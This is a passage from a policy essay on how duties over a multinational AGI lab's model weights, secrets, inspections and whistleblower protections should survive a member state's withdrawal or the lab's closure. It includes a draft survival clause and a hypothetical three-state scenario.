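*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* leaves the same gap. It recommends protecting the know-how that each member brings and sharing what the members develop together, including industrial secrets. It also notes that leading labs rely more on trade secrets than on patents. That makes the terms of exit more important, because a trade secret, unlike a patent, has no fixed expiry date and lasts until someone leaks it. A newer proposal from Uppsala University (2026) would guarantee members access to the partnership's models. The partnership's founders would have to decide whether members who leave keep that access.

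*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a shared lab for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, though the paper leaves aside the rules needed to enforce this. If a member left, the others might worry less about any weights it took than about the rival lab it could now build. A survival clause about weights would not prevent that, so the ban on rival labs would have to survive too.

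Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty with nine founding states. The project would encrypt its weights and give each founder a part, and unlocking them would take six of the nine parts. If three founders left, only the other six could still use the model. If four left, neither group could. The draft has no clause on withdrawal or closure, so it leaves open who would replace the missing parts.

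The new organisation would own the models, but a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would build them under contract. If the organisation closed, the models would lose their owner, but the company's engineers would still know how to train them. Under the draft, members also promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries that stay out of frontier training. A country that had given up its own AI programme in return would want to know whether the promise would still hold after the organisation closed.

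The design follows Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Intelsat began under interim agreements in 1964, moved to permanent ones in 1973, and became a private company in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). A joint AI lab could also end by sale instead of closure, and the 2026 draft already lets members vote to transfer the lab's intellectual property to a company.

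The most demanding exit terms appear in a draft treaty meant to stop AI development rather than share it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of this kind, borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much fuller draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

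Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI, and it must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. However, the exit article gives inspectors no right of access after that year. The remaining members would rely on a right they claim to stop superintelligence projects by any country, member or not, with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. This is a threat rather than a surviving duty, and a treaty cannot by itself make it lawful to use force against non-members.

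Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement that a state can leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and members need time to respond if an outsider starts building one. Inspectors could not finish much in four months, so such an agreement would depend more on duties that continue after a state leaves.

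### Seven duties, one by one

None of these proposals assesses the possible duties one by one. The assessment below is an original argument based on the nuclear and secrecy agreements, and no source endorses all of it. It assumes that the founders have already settled who may keep copies of the weights.

| Duty | What it covers | When it ends | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer or publication | The lab's weights, and derivative models that contain them or that a developer deliberately distilled from the lab's models | When experts find that the model can do nothing dangerous that freely available models cannot | Counts of disks and data leaving the site; tests of suspicious models elsewhere |
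| Security standard | Each retained copy and the machines that hold it | With the ban on transfer, or when the state deletes its last copy | Audits and simulated attacks |
| Limits on use | Biological and chemical weapons, and any other use the founders ruled out for every member | Never for those weapons; otherwise with the ban on transfer | Usage logs, if the state shows them |
| Inspection and incident reports | Sites with copies; thefts, losses and newly found dangers | Inspections with the security standard; reports with the ban on transfer | Comparison of reports with site records |
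| Secrecy | Training methods; each member's own data | Methods: five years after training, or later if publication would be dangerous. Data: when the owner agrees | Signed lists of retained files; otherwise only after a leak |
| Staff duties | Particular secrets that a person learned at the lab | When the information stops being secret | Exit interviews; prosecution |
| Deletion of surplus copies | Backups and old versions that the state may not keep | When they are gone, but again if another turns up | Tests of individual machines; a signed list |

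The ban on transfer matters most because nobody can recall published weights, so one former member could undo every control the others had kept. A government might object that it needs to share the model with its own companies and allies. The blueprint warns against running defence or critical infrastructure on systems whose legal access someone else can revoke. Under the ban, the state could still run the model itself and let domestic companies use it through government servers without giving them the files, but allies would have to wait. An independent panel should decide whether to end the ban, based only on danger, because the remaining members could claim a safety concern to protect a commercial lead.

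A state can keep its promise not to transfer the weights and still have them stolen, so retained copies need a security standard. *Taking control* (2023) lists what MAGIC would need, including closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and regular vulnerability tests. A standard fixed on the day of exit soon becomes outdated, but one that the remaining members keep updating would bind a state that no longer has a vote. The departing state should therefore have a choice between meeting the updated standard and deleting its copy. The clause should also fix how often auditors visit, so that they do not take years to return to a poorly guarded site, as happened at some nuclear sites.

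Limits on use will probably be the hardest to negotiate. Nuclear suppliers rule out all military use, but the blueprint lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits of a joint lab. The lab's founders are unlikely to accept a general ban on military use, and it would be unfair to impose one only on a state that leaves. Defence ministries probably won't show their usage logs to a former partner, which would make this the hardest of the seven duties to verify. But a pledge to limit use would still stop a government from openly ordering forbidden tools, and would give officials and contractors a reason to refuse such an order.

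Inspections let the other states check whether the copies are secure, and incident reports let them respond to a theft in time. A departing state may fear that inspectors from a rival will look at more than the lab's weights. It can reduce this risk by keeping its copies at a separate site and having a say in who inspects it, which the draft by Scher and colleagues also allows. It could end the inspections by deleting its copies, but the other states should keep a right to return if evidence of another copy appears.

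The duty to keep training methods secret should last as long as the methods preserve the lab's lead. Of the 12 combinations of cost and progress worked out earlier, only the slowest gives a lead of more than five years, so five years from the end of training is a reasonable limit. Engineers will object that they cannot separate the lab's secrets from their own skill, so the duty should cover documents, code and named techniques, but not general experience.

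A member's own data needs a different rule, because hospital records are still private after five years. A retained copy of the weights may contain another member's records, and unlearning cannot reliably remove them. A member that cannot accept this risk should keep its records out of training.

Staff need duties of their own because most of the know-how leaves with them. Scher and colleagues would go beyond secrecy by interviewing former researchers in restricted fields and monitoring where they work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so this may be feasible, but it would also put people under surveillance for years because of a job they once held. The same draft cites a better precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. A lab that wants its former staff to stay away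 from a rival should pay them to do so.

Deleting surplus copies of the weights leaves fewer places for a thief to steal them from. Deletion is worth requiring even though it can be verified only on particular machines, because it takes little effort and a forgotten backup is a risk even in an honest state. A signed list of the remaining copies would help in a later dispute, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's certificates did for retained documents.

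### Objections to the whole idea

Some governments might refuse to join a lab whose rules still bound them after they left. Finke expects states to want a realistic way out because their view of AI may change quickly, and warns that they are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Tying most duties to the copies of the weights that a state keeps addresses much of this concern, because a state that took no copy would owe little except secrecy. Nuclear customers have accepted safeguards that outlast their agreements, but they needed the fuel and the main suppliers had agreed on common terms. A state that can download a good open model for free has less reason to accept such conditions.

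The duties could also entrench the power of the states that keep the weights. In Forethought's design, the United States alone could block any decision that requires two-thirds of the votes, including treaty amendments. If a state with that much power also decided when restrictions ended, it could hold back a former partner long after the danger had passed. The same limits should therefore bind the states that stay, and the panel should be independent of them. Those states would still have some advantage, because they would have the newer models.

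Such duties bind honest states more than dishonest ones. A state that plans to cheat can copy the weights before giving notice and then sign a false list. North Korea disobeyed a binding order from the Security Council. The best defence against a determined cheat is to keep the weights in monitored enclaves from the start, because a clause that takes effect at exit comes too late. But some departing states want to comply. Britain wanted to keep its nuclear duties when it left Euratom, and it still needed new rules and inspectors to do so.

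### Safety findings and whistleblowers

A lab could use its secrecy rules to hide evidence that a model is dangerous. CFG recommends whistleblower protection and public safety assessments. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stops someone from reporting a violation or a serious risk of human extinction, forbid retaliation against the person and their family, and offer them asylum. It would also allow the head of the treaty's technical body to publish confidential details if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

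These protections have two weaknesses for a joint lab. They cover violations and extinction risks, so an engineer who found that a medical model gave dangerous advice might not qualify. The exit article also doesn't preserve them, so a state that left would no longer be banned from retaliating, although the remaining members could still offer asylum to someone who got out of that country.

A survival clause should protect current and former staff who report any serious danger. Reports should go first to a regulator or inspector who can see the confidential details. If that body does nothing, the person should be able to publish the finding. Some people will call an ordinary leak a safety report, so this protection should never cover releasing the weights themselves or instructions for causing harm. For example, a former employee could reveal that a model helps people make a toxin, but not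 publish the recipe.

### Domestic law as a second support

A treaty binds states, but companies and their employees will often hold the weights and know the methods. Domestic law can bind those companies and employees directly, and the United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it can do so.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. By 30 June it had lifted the controls on both models,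 according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 was back the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as the first use of export law to control who can merely use a model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. One of the order's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is a weak justification for a rule covering every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order.

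The government also did not publish the order or its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that no other agencies reviewed the order, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress no such review was required.

A government would have a stronger case for controlling weights, because sending someone a file is a transfer in the ordinary sense. A January 2025 US rule covered weights, but Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it.

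Such a law could stop a contractor in the host country from sending a joint lab's weights abroad the day after the lab closed, without a tribunal. But it could also deny other members access to a model they had paid for and keep their researchers from working on it. Because a government can lift its controls within three weeks, domestic law alone also gives former partners little assurance.

The founders should therefore require each state to pass a licensing law for the lab's weights before it receives a copy, and to keep that law for as long as it has a copy. The host should promise not to use export controls to block access or incident reports that the treaty guarantees. A state that had left could still repeal its law, but repeals are normally public, so the other states would know about the breach, whereas they might never learn of a secret transfer.

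### A draft survival clause

The following clause is a new draft based on this reasoning. It relies on a custodian, an outside body that the treaty names to take over the lab's records and inspections if the lab closes.

1. This article applies when the treaty ends, when the parties suspend it, or when a state leaves or the others expel it, for any reason and whether or not the exit is lawful.
2. It covers every model that the lab trained while the state was a member. It also covers derivative models that contain those weights or that someone deliberately trained on the model's outputs. It does not cover ordinary outputs.
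3. A state with a copy may not publish it or pass it on. It must meet the current security standard or delete the copy, and may not use the model for any purpose that the annex forbids. The same limits bind states that stay. Anyone who buys the lab must accept them first.
4. Before leaving, a state deletes every copy it may not keep and signs a list of the rest. It reports and deletes any other copy that turns up later.
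5. The custodian inspects every site with a copy at least once a year. States report any theft, loss or newly found danger within 36 hours and explain it within five days.
6. States and their staff keep training methods secret for five years after the lab finishes training the model, or longer if the panel finds that publication would be dangerous. They keep another member's data secret until that member agrees otherwise.
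7. Anyone may report a danger or a breach to the custodian or a regulator. If neither acts within 90 days, the person may publish the finding, but not weights or instructions for causing harm. States may not punish such reports.
8. An independent panel reviews each model every year. Paragraphs 3 and 5 end for a model when the panel finds that it can do nothing dangerous that freely available models cannot. The ban on using it for biological or chemical weapons does not end.
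9. The custodian, the panel and binding arbitration continue as long as any duty in this article does. The members pay for them in advance, and each state keeps the domestic laws needed to enforce this article.
10. The states that were members when the lab trained a model can change the duties over it only if they all agree.

Paragraph 1 includes the words "for any reason" because the clause in the US-Russian plutonium agreement did not cover the way Russia left. The 36 hours and five days in paragraph 5 come from the dispute procedure that Scher and colleagues drafted. The 90 days in paragraph 7 are a judgement, and the founders could reasonably choose another figure.

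### A three-state lab loses a member and then closes

Suppose states D, E and F set up a joint lab in D. At the end of year 3, the lab finishes training Model One, partly on records from F's hospitals. Each state keeps a copy in a secure enclave, and E fine-tunes its copy into a medical model. At the start of year 5, E gives a year's notice that it will leave.

The whole treaty binds E during that year. E deletes two backups and signs a list with two entries, its copy of Model One and the medical model. A university in E has trained a small model on public web text that happened to include some of Model One's answers. Paragraph 2 excludes that model, so E does not list it.

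E's withdrawal takes effect at the start of year 6. Under Article 70 alone, D and F would have to argue that the ban on transfer arose from carrying out the treaty and not just from its text, but paragraph 3 makes that argument unnecessary. When E wants to give Model One to an ally, D agrees but F refuses, and under paragraph 10 F's refusal is enough to stop the transfer. One of E's engineers joins a start-up, where she may use her general skills but may not hand over the lab's training code until the end of year 8.

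At the end of year 7, D and F finish Model Two. E has no rights or duties over it. The following spring, a contractor in E discovers that the medical model will explain how to make a toxin if someone asks in the right way. The health ministry would prefer to keep this quiet, so the contractor tells the custodian under paragraph 7. The custodian warns D and F, who find the same flaw in their own copies of Model One.

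E might instead have shut the inspectors out in year 6. D and F could have obtained a binding award against E, but no tribunal could have forced it to open the building. Their protection would have depended on the precautions they took before E left. If E needed key shares held by D and F to run the model, D and F could have withheld them. If E had an unencrypted copy, D and F would have had little recourse except diplomatic and economic pressure.

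In year 9, D and F close the lab. The treaty ends for both of them, and the organisation that employed the inspectors disappears. Under paragraph 9, the custodian continues the inspections in all three countries, using money the members contributed years earlier. D and F must keep Model Two's training methods secret until the end of year 12. If they want to sell Model Two to a company, they can change the terms without asking E, because E was not a member when the lab trained the model.

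In year 11 the panel finds that freely available models still cannot help people break into computer systems as well as Model One can, so the restrictions continue. A year later they can, and the panel lifts the restrictions on Model One. E no longer has to admit inspectors or meet the security standard, and it may give the model to its ally.

But the weights may still contain records from F's hospitals, and F has not agreed to disclose those. E could therefore breach paragraph 6 by passing on a model that paragraph 3 no longer restricts. F might also use its patients' privacy as an excuse to hold back a competitor. If the two disagree, the arbitrators should require F to show that someone can extract the records from the model. If F does, E may keep using its copy but may not pass it on.
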